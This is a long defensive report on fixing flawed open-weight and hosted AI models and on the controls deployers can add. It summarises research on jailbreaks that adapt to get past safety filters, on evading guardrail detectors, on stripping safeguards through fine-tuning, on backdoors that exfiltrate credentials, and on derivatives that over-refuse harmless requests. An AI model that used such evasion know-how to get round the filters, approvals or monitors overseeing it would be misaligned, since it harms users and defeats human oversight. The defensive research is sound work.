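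A fallback from the same provider may fail at the same time. Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement for Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes of increased errors on 17 June. The Next Web (2026) reported errors across several Claude models on 23 June. Neither source links the errors to the suspension, and Opus models had errors before it too. A product that has to stay available needs a fallback from a second company, or a way for staff to do the work without AI.

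Fallback models can also be retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June, three days after suspending Fable 5. A firm that had named either as its backup and never revisited the plan would have been able to use it for only a weekend. Claude Marketplaces (2026) suggested searching the code for the date in the models' names to find every call that needed updating. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* puts that model's end of life no earlier than 9 June 2027, but such dates apply only to planned retirement and did not prevent the June suspension.

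The deployer also needs a record of which model answered each request, through which cloud service and when. The model's name alone is not enough, as Fable 5's change of filter showed. If a product reroutes refused requests, the record should include the model that finally answered, so that staff can find the affected answers if that model turns out to be flawed.

The deployer and its supplier each need a named contact who can be reached outside office hours. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening. An insurer that uses a claims assistant needs to know whom to call at the software firm on a Saturday, and the firm needs to know who at the insurer can approve switching to the fallback.

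## Why a fix to open weights seldom reaches the derivatives

Customers on the current version of a hosted model get a repair with their next request, but when a developer repairs open weights, it publishes a new file and every existing derivative stays as it was. The derivatives' owners have to bring the repair into models they have already changed, and simply adding it can fail.

### Why adding the fix can fail

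If a base model has weights W, a fine-tuned derivative has weights W + D, where D is everything its owner changed. The developer repairs the base with a change P and publishes W + P. The obvious way for the derivative's owner to get both changes is to add P, which gives W + D + P.

The weights of a neural network multiply one another as a signal passes through the layers, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of others. Suppose a model has two weights, 2 and 3, and its output is their product, 6. Fine-tuning adds 1 to the 2, which alone raises the output by 3. The fix adds 1 to the 3, which alone raises it by 2. Adding these effects predicts an output of 11, but the output with both changes is 3 × 4 = 12. If each change were 10 instead of 1, the prediction would be 56 and the true output 12 × 13 = 156.

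The same thing happens with billions of weights. Let *g* measure some behaviour, such as how readily the model refuses a harmful request. For fairly small changes:

*g*(W + D + P) ≈ *g*(W) + (effect of D alone) + (effect of P alone) + DᵀHP

H is a table that records, for every pair of weights, how much the effect of changing one depends on the other. The last term is the interaction between the fine-tuning and the fix. It is small if D and P are both small, or if they change weights that hardly influence each other's effect. The owner can't tell from the size of the files whether the interaction is small, so they have to test the result.

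The fix also takes a different form for each kind of derivative.

| Derivative | How to bring in the fix | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | Load it on the repaired base | Its owner trained it to work with the old weights |
| Fine-tuned model | Add P to its weights | D and P may interact |
| Quantised copy | Quantise the repaired model again | The publisher has to do it, or someone else has to replace the copy |
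| Merge | Repeat the merge with the repaired parent | Someone has to know the recipe |
| Distilled model | Collect new answers and train again | It may contain none of the base's weights |

A merge that averages W with another model contains only half of W, so its owner should add only half of P.

### One patch for a whole family

Researchers have tried to make a single patch that works on every derivative of a base model. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless, and most of their experiments test patches meant to restore them. Fixing a newly found flaw is a slightly different problem.

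In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a copy they had deliberately made unsafe, and called the difference between their weights a *safety vector*. Using a technique called *task arithmetic*, they added half of this vector to derivatives fine-tuned for programming, mathematics, and following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. The average harmfulness score fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for derivatives made with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones. The derivatives kept most of their skill at their tasks.

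Adding the same amount of a safety vector to every derivative could go wrong. Suppose a fine-tuned model equals the base plus a useful change, minus some multiple λ of the safety vector. Adding γ times the vector leaves a shortfall of λ − γ. If γ is the same for every derivative, one that lost a lot of safety gets too little of the vector, and one that lost almost none gets too much. The excess does harm because, according to *LSSF* (2026), part of a raw safety vector suppresses the model's general performance.

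Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *TRACE*. They fine-tuned one model on harmful examples, as a malicious customer might, and another to summarise conversations. They then applied the safety vector to both at the same strength. As they increased it, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the summarising model's score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

Their own method trains the patch instead of calculating it by subtraction. It alternates between two steps:

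1. The base model takes a training step on harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it slightly less safe.
2. The researchers freeze the model and adjust the patch until the patched model refuses harmful requests again and still does ordinary tasks.

The model gets steadily worse during this process, so the patch has to work on both mildly and badly damaged versions. The result is one small adapter for each base model. In tests on derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, at least 94% of answers to harmful requests were safe in each of the twelve set-ups, and accuracy on the derivatives' own tasks stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' accuracy.

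These are the best published results for a portable patch, but the researchers made all the derivatives themselves. They did not study attackers who adapt to the patch or finer judgements about which requests to refuse, leaving both for later work. They designed the method for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider keeps every customer's model on its own servers and can patch each one in about half a second. A developer of open weights could publish the same adapter, but each owner would have to install it.

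### Patches on derivatives that strangers made

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch on derivatives that other people had published on Hugging Face. They looked for a direction *v* in the model's internal signals that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The patch strengthens what the model writes along *v* by adding λ*v*(*v*ᵀM) to a weight matrix M. A λ of 0.2 increases the base's contribution along *v* by a fifth. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one graphics chip for a small model, and an owner can attach or remove the patch without retraining.

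Eight derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.2 points below Meta's instruction-tuned model across tests of safety, misuse for cyber attacks, wrongly refusing harmless requests, and general ability. The patch recovered 2.3 of those points. On safety alone, the derivatives had lost 4.9 points and the patch added 8.5, which left them safer on average than the official model.

The patch did less well on four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B. Fine-tuning had mostly made these models refuse more harmless requests, lowering their score for answering such requests by 20.1 points, but had not made them less safe on average. The patch recovered about 36% of the overall loss, but gains in safety more often came with losses in general ability or in answering harmless requests. A developer that sent every owner the same safety patch could therefore make some derivatives worse at their tasks without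 fixing anything.

Han and Takahashi also found that fine-tuning had moved the refusal direction much more in some derivatives than in others. On a scale where 1 means no movement, derivatives in the Llama family ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) had found almost no change in the safety-related signals of fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B. The results may differ because Han and Takahashi included public derivatives whose makers had removed refusals on purpose. The amount of movement was also a poor guide to how much a derivative had deteriorated, so owners can't use it in place of testing.

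Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, repaired models without changing their weights. Their patch is a set of 50 learned input vectors that the software places before each prompt. It adds 0.003% to the parameters of Llama 2 7B and reduced toxic output by 69%, compared with 73% for a much larger adapter. They trained each patch for the specific model it would repair, so their results give little evidence of how well a patch would work on a derivative.

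Researchers tested ways to combine two fixes from the same developer. A patch against toxic language cut the share of prompts that produced it from 100% to 43%, but averaging that patch with one against gender bias returned the share to 100%. Training a single patch on both problems in turn, with reminders of the earlier one, gave 58%. Two fixes from the same developer can therefore interfere with each other before anyone fine-tunes the model, so a developer that finds a second flaw should test a combined patch before releasing it.

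Image models offer a more hopeful precedent. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) describes a tiny adapter that stops an image generator from producing a chosen concept, and reports that the same adapter also works on most other models of the same general type.

None of these experiments matches the invented incident, in which the base model itself has a jailbreak and strangers own the derivatives. Li and colleagues repaired damage they had caused themselves. Han and Takahashi used ready-made test prompts and did not search for new jailbreaks against the patched models. A general patch that makes models refuse more often may weaken the jailbreak, but the developer would have to run its own test set on patched derivatives before recommending the patch.

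### Moving the fine-tuning to a new base

The order of addition doesn't matter, so an owner can also add D to the repaired base and get the same W + P + D. Several research teams have tried this with whole new versions of a base model, which amounts to a very large P.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, trained adapters on Qwen2 7B and loaded them unchanged on Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives scores out of 100.

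| Test | Adapter on the old base | Same adapter on the new base | Adapter trained to be portable, on the new base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the right ending for a text (HellaSwag) | 93.1 | 35.4 | 93.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 73.1 | 18.1 | 63.3 |
| School science (ARC-c) | 78.8 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.6 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 |

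The same update that halved the score in mathematics raised it in coding, so an owner who tested only coding would have approved the new combination. Gu and colleagues found that the layers that mainly store knowledge had changed a lot between versions, while the layers that relate words to one another had changed little. They made adapters more portable by switching off random parts of the knowledge layers during fine-tuning, which taught the adapter not to depend on them. An owner has to do this before the base model changes, and most will not have done so.

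Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) had better results with Llama in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took the changes Meta made to turn Llama 3.0 8B into an instruction-following model and added them to the base Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on school mathematics rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, compared with 86.5% for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

To find out when this works, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on the same mathematics data. The last snapshot scored 65.5% before any fine-tuning. Adding the changes that fine-tuning had made to the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly better than the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last snapshot directly. Adding the changes from the earliest snapshot instead lowered the score to 19.6%. They concluded that transfer works best when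 the two versions are close and no model on the straight line between their weights performs poorly.

A narrow safety repair should change a model much less than a year of further training would, so owners probably have better odds of success than the Qwen results suggest. Developers can improve those odds by keeping P small and publishing it as a separate file. They could also add P to a few popular derivatives and report the results.

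If the developer retrains the base from scratch, the units inside its layers may end up in a different order, and D will no longer line up with them. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to reorder D to match, without training or data. Owners who secretly rearranged their own weights to block inherited jailbreaks, as Tan and colleagues recommend, have to rearrange P in the same way before they add it.

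### Repeating the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning again on the repaired base is more dependable, because the new D can then adjust to P. The resulting model still needs a safety test, since the fine-tuning may weaken or remove the repair.

Repeating a fine-tuning run costs a small owner little in computing. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for Turkish, Sinhala and Malagasy on four high-end graphics chips, with about 15,000 examples for each language. If such a run took a day and each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be about $200. The owner's time is likely to cost more, and an owner who no longer has the training data can't repeat the run at all. Gu and colleagues point out that keeping users' data for this purpose is itself a privacy risk.

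Large owners usually have the data, but their training costs far more. If Moonshot repaired the Kimi base, Cursor would have to repeat all its own training for Composer 2 to use it, and that training took far more computing than training the base did. Cursor would more likely train the repair into its finished model, which would still be built on the old base.

A compromise is to add D to the repaired base and then train briefly from there. Lin and colleagues found that models learned faster and were more accurate when trained from this starting point than from the new base alone.

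### Copies that nobody updates

Suppose Alibaba repaired Qwen2.5-7B. The repair would reach the insurer's claims assistant only if Alibaba also repaired the Instruct version, bartowski quantised that again, and the software firm tested its adapter on the new copy and sent the result to the insurer. The insurer could not override the versions underneath, unlike the owner of a Java application, who could override the version of Log4j it used.

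Hugging Face has a partial update channel. A developer can replace the files in a model's repository without changing the model's name, and programs that load the model by name will normally fetch the new files the next time they connect. An adapter usually refers to its base model by name too, so a product that loads the two together would get W + P + D without anyone having tested it. Gu and colleagues' results show how badly that could turn out. Developers should therefore publish a repaired model under a new name and put a notice on the old page, unless the repair is very small. Product owners who want to avoid unexpected changes can specify the exact revision they tested.

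Many repositories have no active maintainer to apply the fix. A student who uploaded a derivative for a course project may never log in again, and neither the base model's developer nor the derivative's users can edit the student's repository.

In the invented incident, about 2,250 of the 3,000 declared derivatives are vulnerable to the jailbreak. Suppose the developer publishes a repaired base, half of those models still have an active owner, half of those owners act, and the repair works four times out of five. That would fix 450 derivatives and leave 1,800 vulnerable. If the 450 included the most popular quantised copies, most new downloads would still be safe, so the developer should help the publishers of those copies first.

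Some owners don't want the repair because they removed the safeguards on purpose. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. They add that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team that tested 21 leading open-weight models in 2026 could strip the protections from all of them.

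Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious. A portable patch can't help here, since nobody can make a model's owner install it. Han and Takahashi warn that the information in a published safety patch could also help someone weaken a model.

### Repairs that did spread

Some faults in open models have been repaired quickly across many copies. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, llama.cpp, a popular program for running quantised models, mishandled the model's *tokeniser*, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. The developers fixed this within weeks. Older model files lacked a label that the corrected program needed, so the program warned users in capital letters that quality would suffer and advised them to regenerate the file. Publishers of popular quantised copies converted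 the originals again and replaced their files.

In January 2025 Unsloth, a firm that makes fine-tuning software, reported mistakes in the tokeniser settings and *chat template* of Microsoft's Phi-4. A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Microsoft put the corrections into its own release.

These repairs didn't change the weights, so they couldn't interact with anyone's fine-tuning, and publishers could regenerate a file without retraining or much testing. Owners also wanted the repairs because the faults made their own models worse, whereas a jailbreak does a model's owner no visible harm until somebody uses it.

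The warning in llama.cpp is still worth copying. Programs that run models could check the base model named in a file against a public list of flawed models and show the user a notice. The notice would reach people who never revisit the page they downloaded from. It wouldn't appear for files that don't name their base model, and an owner could ignore or remove the warning.

### Licences that ask for updates

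Under a few licences, users are expected to keep up to date. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which came with early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, requires them to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. It also reserves the developer's right to update the model electronically and to restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that breaks the licence.

The clause requiring reasonable efforts to update has had little practical force. The developer cannot send an update directly to a downloaded copy. The licence does not define "reasonable efforts", so a firm could argue that it isn't reasonable to adopt a new version that breaks its product. People who publish derivatives must pass on the licence's restrictions on use, but they can set different terms for the rest, so their own users may have no duty to update. The Apache and MIT licences, which are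 far more common on Hugging Face, contain no such duty.

Licence terms are hard to enforce even when their wording is clear. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbids. A developer would find it even harder to sue thousands of hobbyists for running last year's version. A clause requiring updates could help in a contract between companies, where the supplier knows the customer and they can agree on how soon to install a repair.

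### Releases that came back after deletion

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, and took it down within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. Users had already downloaded the models and put copies, some of them quantised, back on Hugging Face. Two of the three models were under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute them. The case shows that a developer can lose control of a release within a day, although nobody had shown that these models were dangerous. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also stayed in circulation after its publisher deleted it in August 2024.

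Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI couldn't have reversed that release, because nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing the copies they have.

Deleting the original still reduces the number of new users. The UK AI Security Institute recommends replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, which makes the old one obsolete sooner. Replacement may protect more people than any patch, because many users will move to a better model for their own reasons. It does less for firms that have built a product on the old model and don't want to test a new one.

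### Whether anyone can recall open weights

Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this does not make a ban pointless. People would have to get a dangerous model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and he argues that US law can reach all of these. Illegal copies would remain, as pirated films do, but ordinary companies would avoid them.

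He quotes the opposite view from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI. Peng expects a ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because the weights spread around the world in minutes and bad actors abroad would download them.

MacCarthy goes too far in saying that bad actors would need these services, since they can pass copies to one another directly. They can also run small models themselves, as a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and runs on a laptop. But a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes, and few individuals own a machine that can run it, so a cloud company's refusal would be a real obstacle. The company would still have to know what its customer was running, and although it can remove a model from its own catalogue, it doesn't normally inspect the files that customers load onto rented machines.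 MacCarthy accepts that providers outside US jurisdiction are a gap, and he proposes closing it through cooperation with China.

He is right, though, about the firms that matter most when a base model turns out to be flawed. An insurer or its software supplier gets models from well-known sites and has no reason to seek out a banned copy, so if Hugging Face and the large cloud companies stopped offering a backdoored model, most new products would avoid it. But Özcan and colleagues are right about the copies already in use. Delisting a model ends its distribution on those sites but does not recall existing copies, so an insurer that installed its assistant last year would notice nothing.

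Delisting derivatives is harder than delisting the original. A platform can find exact copies by their fingerprints, but it often has no record of which base model a derivative came from. Deleting a model can also remove the warning about it. It would be better to block the download but keep the page online, with the warning at the top and a link to the repaired version, so that users who return after a failed build can see why it failed.

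A backdoor justifies this treatment for the original, its exact copies and every derivative with a confirmed link to it, because their owners can't show that the models are clean. A jailbreak usually doesn't justify it. In the invented incident, delisting all 3,000 declared derivatives would remove roughly 750 that don't have the flaw, and many of their users would switch to other models that have their own jailbreaks.

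## Controls a deployer can apply while the flaw remains

If no repair is available, a deployer that learns its product runs on a flawed base model can put compensating controls around the product or stop using it. The table starts with the controls that depend most on knowing what the attack looks like.

| Control | What somebody has to know | What it suits | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
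| Filters on requests and answers | What the attack or its result looks like | A known jailbreak | Reworded attacks |
| Limits on users and topics | Who the honest users are and what they ask about | Jailbreaks in public products | Attacks by permitted users on permitted topics |
| Fewer tools and permissions | What the product needs to do its job | Jailbreaks and backdoors | Misuse of the tools that remain |
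| Blocked outbound traffic | Which addresses the product needs | Backdoors that send data out | Permitted addresses, and harmful answers to users |
| Removal of credentials | Which passwords and keys the product can read | Backdoors and jailbreaks that steal access | Credentials stolen earlier |
| Human approval | What a bad action looks like | Rare, serious actions | Mistakes by tired or hurried reviewers |
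| Change of model | Whether the replacement has the flaw too | Any flaw in the weights | The replacement's own flaws |
| Shutdown | Nothing about the attack | Any flaw | Harm already done |

The insurer in the earlier example can't apply all of these controls alone. It runs its own network and user accounts, so it can cut the claims assistant off from the internet on the day of the warning. But the filters and the list of tools are usually inside the product, where only the software firm can change them.

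### Who has to supply the controls

Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly published guidance, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, in October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), Microsoft's announcement, describes it as a shared taxonomy with evaluations and controls. According to Help Net Security, the guidance's main point is that the developer of a hosted model often provides filters and security monitoring, while open weights often come as just the model files. Whoever runs those files may have to add the missing protections.

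The guidance lists 30 types of risk in five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and the way people interact with AI. One jailbreak can fall into several groups. In the insurer's case, it could let a stranger get false claims approved, which is a cybersecurity problem, or read another customer's file, which is a data protection problem. Each problem needs a different control, so the insurer has to work out what the jailbreak could do in its own product before choosing controls.

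Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to layer controls that they can change quickly, because retraining and redistributing a model may lag behind new threats. They list input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limiting and human oversight. They warn that attackers may read the same notices as defenders, so a deployer should act promptly once a flaw is public. Both companies sell products to firms that run open models and benefit when those firms feel safe doing so, but the advice would be sound from any source. They plan later papers on the systems and applications built around a model, where most of these controls belong.

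The deployer may also have to pay for a failure. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, notes that an organisation hosting open weights itself may have no supplier promising to cover losses from harmful or inaccurate answers. The insurer is better placed than most because it has a contract with the software firm and can ask for such a promise.

The UK AI Security Institute divides safeguards for open-weight models into changes to the model, scaffolding around it and procedures. A deployer that has no repair is mostly limited to scaffolding and procedures. The Institute describes its ratings of these techniques as its researchers' best guesses, so a deployer should test a control on its own product before relying on it.

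### Filters on requests and answers

An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. The simplest filters look for fixed words or patterns, so an attacker can evade them by rewording. A *guard model*, a classifier built from a language model, can recognise many wordings of the same request.

An output filter depends less on knowing the attack. If it detects instructions for making a weapon, it can block them whichever jailbreak produced them. The product must either hold back each answer until the filter has checked it, which makes users wait longer, or show the answer as it is generated and sometimes cut it off partway through.

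Deployers can download guard models, but many are derived from other models. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, and Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3, so a flaw in the base model could also be present in the guard. A deployer worried about a Qwen model should choose a guard from another family and test the jailbreak on the guard alone.

Filters can't detect some flaws. When a hiring model marks down applicants from one region, each score looks ordinary, and the flaw is visible only across many applicants. The deployer has to stop using the model for that decision until someone repairs it.

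### How filters perform against people who adapt

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Filtering both requests and answers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

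Anthropic then invited the public to try making the filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week in February 2025, 339 people took part. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters made success rare and laborious, but people who could see what the filters blocked and change their approach still succeeded.

Anthropic described a successor to its Constitutional Classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in 1,700 hours of testing nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The method triggered a great many blocks before it succeeded, so an operator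 that counts blocked requests across its accounts may notice such an attack in time.

Most filters are much weaker than these. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported that almost no attacks got through. They tailored attacks to each defence, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Four of the twelve were filter models. Automated search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth about 70% of the time. These results are compatible with the 4.4% figure because that figure comes from attacks prepared in advance, while the attackers in this study kept adapting their attacks to get through.

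Attackers can sometimes practise without access to the product. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six detection systems, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and in some cases evaded them completely. They also showed that studying a detector they could run themselves helped them evade one whose internal workings they couldn't inspect. A deployer that uses a public guard model should therefore not reveal which one it uses, and should expect some attackers to find out.

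### The filter in the invented incident

Suppose the jailbreak in the invented incident succeeds in 40% of attempts on the claims assistant, and the software firm adds a filter that stops 90% of attempts. An attempt now succeeds only if it gets past the filter and then works on the model. If the two events are independent, the success rate falls to 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%.

If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tries 50 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96^50).

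| Attempts | Chance of at least one success without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 92% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 34% |
| 50 | Almost certain | 87% |

The calculation assumes that a jailbreak is equally likely to work on the model whether or not it gets past the filter, which is doubtful. The odd wordings that slip past a filter may also confuse the model, which would bring the true figure below 4%. Or the attempts that slip past may be the most skilful ones, which also work best on the model, and the true figure would be higher. With these two rates, the combined figure could be anything from 0% to 10%, and at 10%, at least one of 50 tries would almost certainly succeed. The firm can avoid the assumption by sending its test set through the whole product and counting the harmful answers that reach the user.

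The second assumption is that each try is independent. Suppose instead that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same wording, and that one wording in ten gets past it. Someone who sends one wording 50 times then has about a 10% chance of success instead of 87%, because the filter blocks either every try or none. But a wording that gets through will keep getting through, and whoever finds it can post it online for others to use. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each block has better odds than in either calculation. If practice let them get nine attempts in ten past the filter, each try would succeed 36% of the time, and five tries would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

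Filters also block honest requests. If a product receives a million requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the honest ones, it turns away about 5,000 of them. Suppose 100 of the requests are attacks and the filter catches 90. Staff who reviewed the day's blocks would find about 55 honest requests for every attack, and would soon stop looking closely. At 0.05%, the rate Anthropic reports for its newer filters, the product would wrongly block about 500 requests a day.

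Those rates come from general traffic and can be worse in a specialised product. An insurer's customers, for example, routinely write about fires, break-ins and poisonings. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes a defence agency analyst who asks a model to summarise public reporting on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. A filter that reacts to vocabulary would block the legitimate summary along with the harmful request, and one that accepts the stated purpose could allow both.

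A deployer therefore has to test honest requests alongside harmful ones. Some public benchmarks now do this, including the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which adopted NVIDIA and Microsoft's risk taxonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The index compares models, so it can't show how a particular filter will treat an insurer's customers. The insurer needs to test the filter on a sample of its own past requests. By the rule of three, it would have to run 600 honest requests without a block to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5%.

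### Limits on users and topics

Attackers get past the filter by retrying, so the simplest way to strengthen it is to limit retries. Suppose the claims assistant locks an account after three blocked requests. With the invented rates and the same independence assumptions, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the account locks falls from 87% to about 12%. This works for an insurer whose customers log in with a policy number. It does little for an anonymous public chatbot, where an attacker can open a new session or account in seconds. Honest customers whose claims keep triggering the filter will also lose access, so someone has to be able to unlock accounts quickly.

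A deployer can go further and restrict the product to people it knows. An insurer that offers an assistant to both staff and customers could withdraw it from customers until the flaw is repaired. Staff can misuse a product too, but there are fewer of them, they could lose their jobs, and their requests are easier to trace.

Unlike a harm filter, which looks for forbidden requests, a topic limit accepts only permitted ones. In an insurance product, for example, a separate program can check whether each request concerns a claim and reject everything else, including new jailbreaks. The check must run outside the flawed model, because a jailbreak may override an instruction such as "discuss only insurance" in the model's own prompt. Attackers can still hide a harmful request inside a claim. Where the product allows it, replacing the free text box with a form makes this harder, because a customer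 who picks a date and a type of damage from a list can't type a jailbreak.

### Limits on what the system can do

If the flaw is a backdoor and nobody knows the trigger, the dependable controls are those that limit the damage when the model misbehaves. An input filter can't be designed to detect an unknown trigger. An output filter might catch some results, such as a harmful answer or a password written out in full, but whoever planted the backdoor could have trained the model to write in a form the filter misses.

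Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to find the dangerous combinations. It concerns *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In any one session without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities:

- reading input from people the operator doesn't trust
- reading private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

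The claims assistant has all three if it reads customers' letters, looks up their files and sends replies. Meta wrote the rule for sound models that receive hostile input. If a model may contain a backdoor, any input might contain the trigger, so the deployer should treat every input as untrusted. Under the rule, the deployer can then give the model private data or let it act, but not both.

**Tools and permissions.** The insurer lists every tool the assistant can call and disconnects those the job doesn't strictly need. The assistant has to read claims and draft replies, but a clerk can approve payments, even if automating that is convenient. The insurer also narrows the permissions within each tool. An assistant that handles one claim at a time needs the file for that claim, not search access to the whole customer database. The program behind the tool must enforce this limit, because a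 flawed model may request any file.

**Outbound traffic.** A firewall rule can let the machine that runs the model contact only a short list of addresses. The list can be nearly empty if the model runs on the insurer's own servers, but it must include at least the operator's address if the model is hosted. The rule would have stopped the backdoor that ProjectDiscovery planted from sending out a coding project's credentials. Data can still leave by permitted routes. A model that writes to customers could put one customer's details in another's letter, and a program that is allowed to look up internet names can hide data in the lookups unless the firewall restricts those too.

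A closed network also doesn't stop a model from giving harmful answers. Scale AI's analyst works on a network with no outside connection, but a jailbroken model there could still explain how to cause the accident. Network limits help against backdoors that steal or sabotage, but they do little when the danger is the text itself.

Programs often keep passwords and access keys in files or settings that the model can read. The deployer should move them to a separate program, which checks each of the model's requests and returns the record it needs without revealing the key. If a backdoor may have been active for some time, a thief may already have copies of the credentials. The deployer then also has to cancel and replace every credential the model could have read since it was installed, much as Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens.

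A backdoor can also do harm through output that people use elsewhere. Zentera, which sells access controls, cites tests by the security firm CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Contextual details unrelated to the coding task raised the likelihood of severely insecure code by up to 50%. Zentera argues that firms should control what an agent can reach because testing can't certify the absence of hidden behaviour. That argument is sound, but limits on the agent don't prevent the damage insecure code does after a programmer copies it into a product.

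### Human approval

If an action such as sending a payment is too useful to remove but too dangerous to leave to the model, the deployer can have the product prepare it and wait for a person to approve it. The reviewer only needs to recognise a payment that shouldn't go out, and doesn't have to know about the jailbreak or trigger behind it.

The reviewer has to see the details of the action itself, such as the payee, the amount and the original claim, because a summary written by the flawed model may be part of the deception. For code, the reviewer has to read the changes and have enough skill to spot an insecure one.

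Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions works only as well as that person pays attention. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but approving nearly every request becomes a habit. Reducing the number of requests helps. Anthropic also reported that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer, and no longer asking about anything inside it, cut requests by 84%. Limits on tools and network access therefore make approval work better, so a deployer should put them in place first.

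Having staff check every payment also takes time. If the claims assistant prepares 400 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the insurer needs more than 13 hours of work a day, or about two people. It could reserve full checks for payments above a certain sum, but an attacker who learns the sum will stay below it.

### Changing the model or switching it off

Switching to another model removes the flaw if the replacement comes from a different family and passes the same test. The deployer should already have a tested fallback (see the section on hosted models). Deployers of open weights should also be careful with the new files, which are often in the Pickle format, which can run code when loaded. F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warns against treating a repository's own scan as a guarantee of safety. Formats that store only numbers avoid the problem. If no such format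 is available, the deployer should first load the files on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

Replacing a backdoored model does not undo what the model has already done. Any notes it wrote that the product feeds back into later conversations remain, as do any changes it made to code or records. The insurer would have to check all of these from the date it installed the model.

For some products, none of the controls is good enough. The deployer should switch off a product when a single failure could cause irreversible harm and no person checks its actions first. One example is a home medical adviser that talks directly to patients, because the harm would come from its ordinary advice and removing a tool wouldn't prevent it. An internal search assistant that only reads public documents can probably keep running, even with a suspected backdoor. Switching off is easier when staff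 still know how to do the job without the product, so the insurer should keep a paper or spreadsheet version of its claims process and use it occasionally.

### The record to keep

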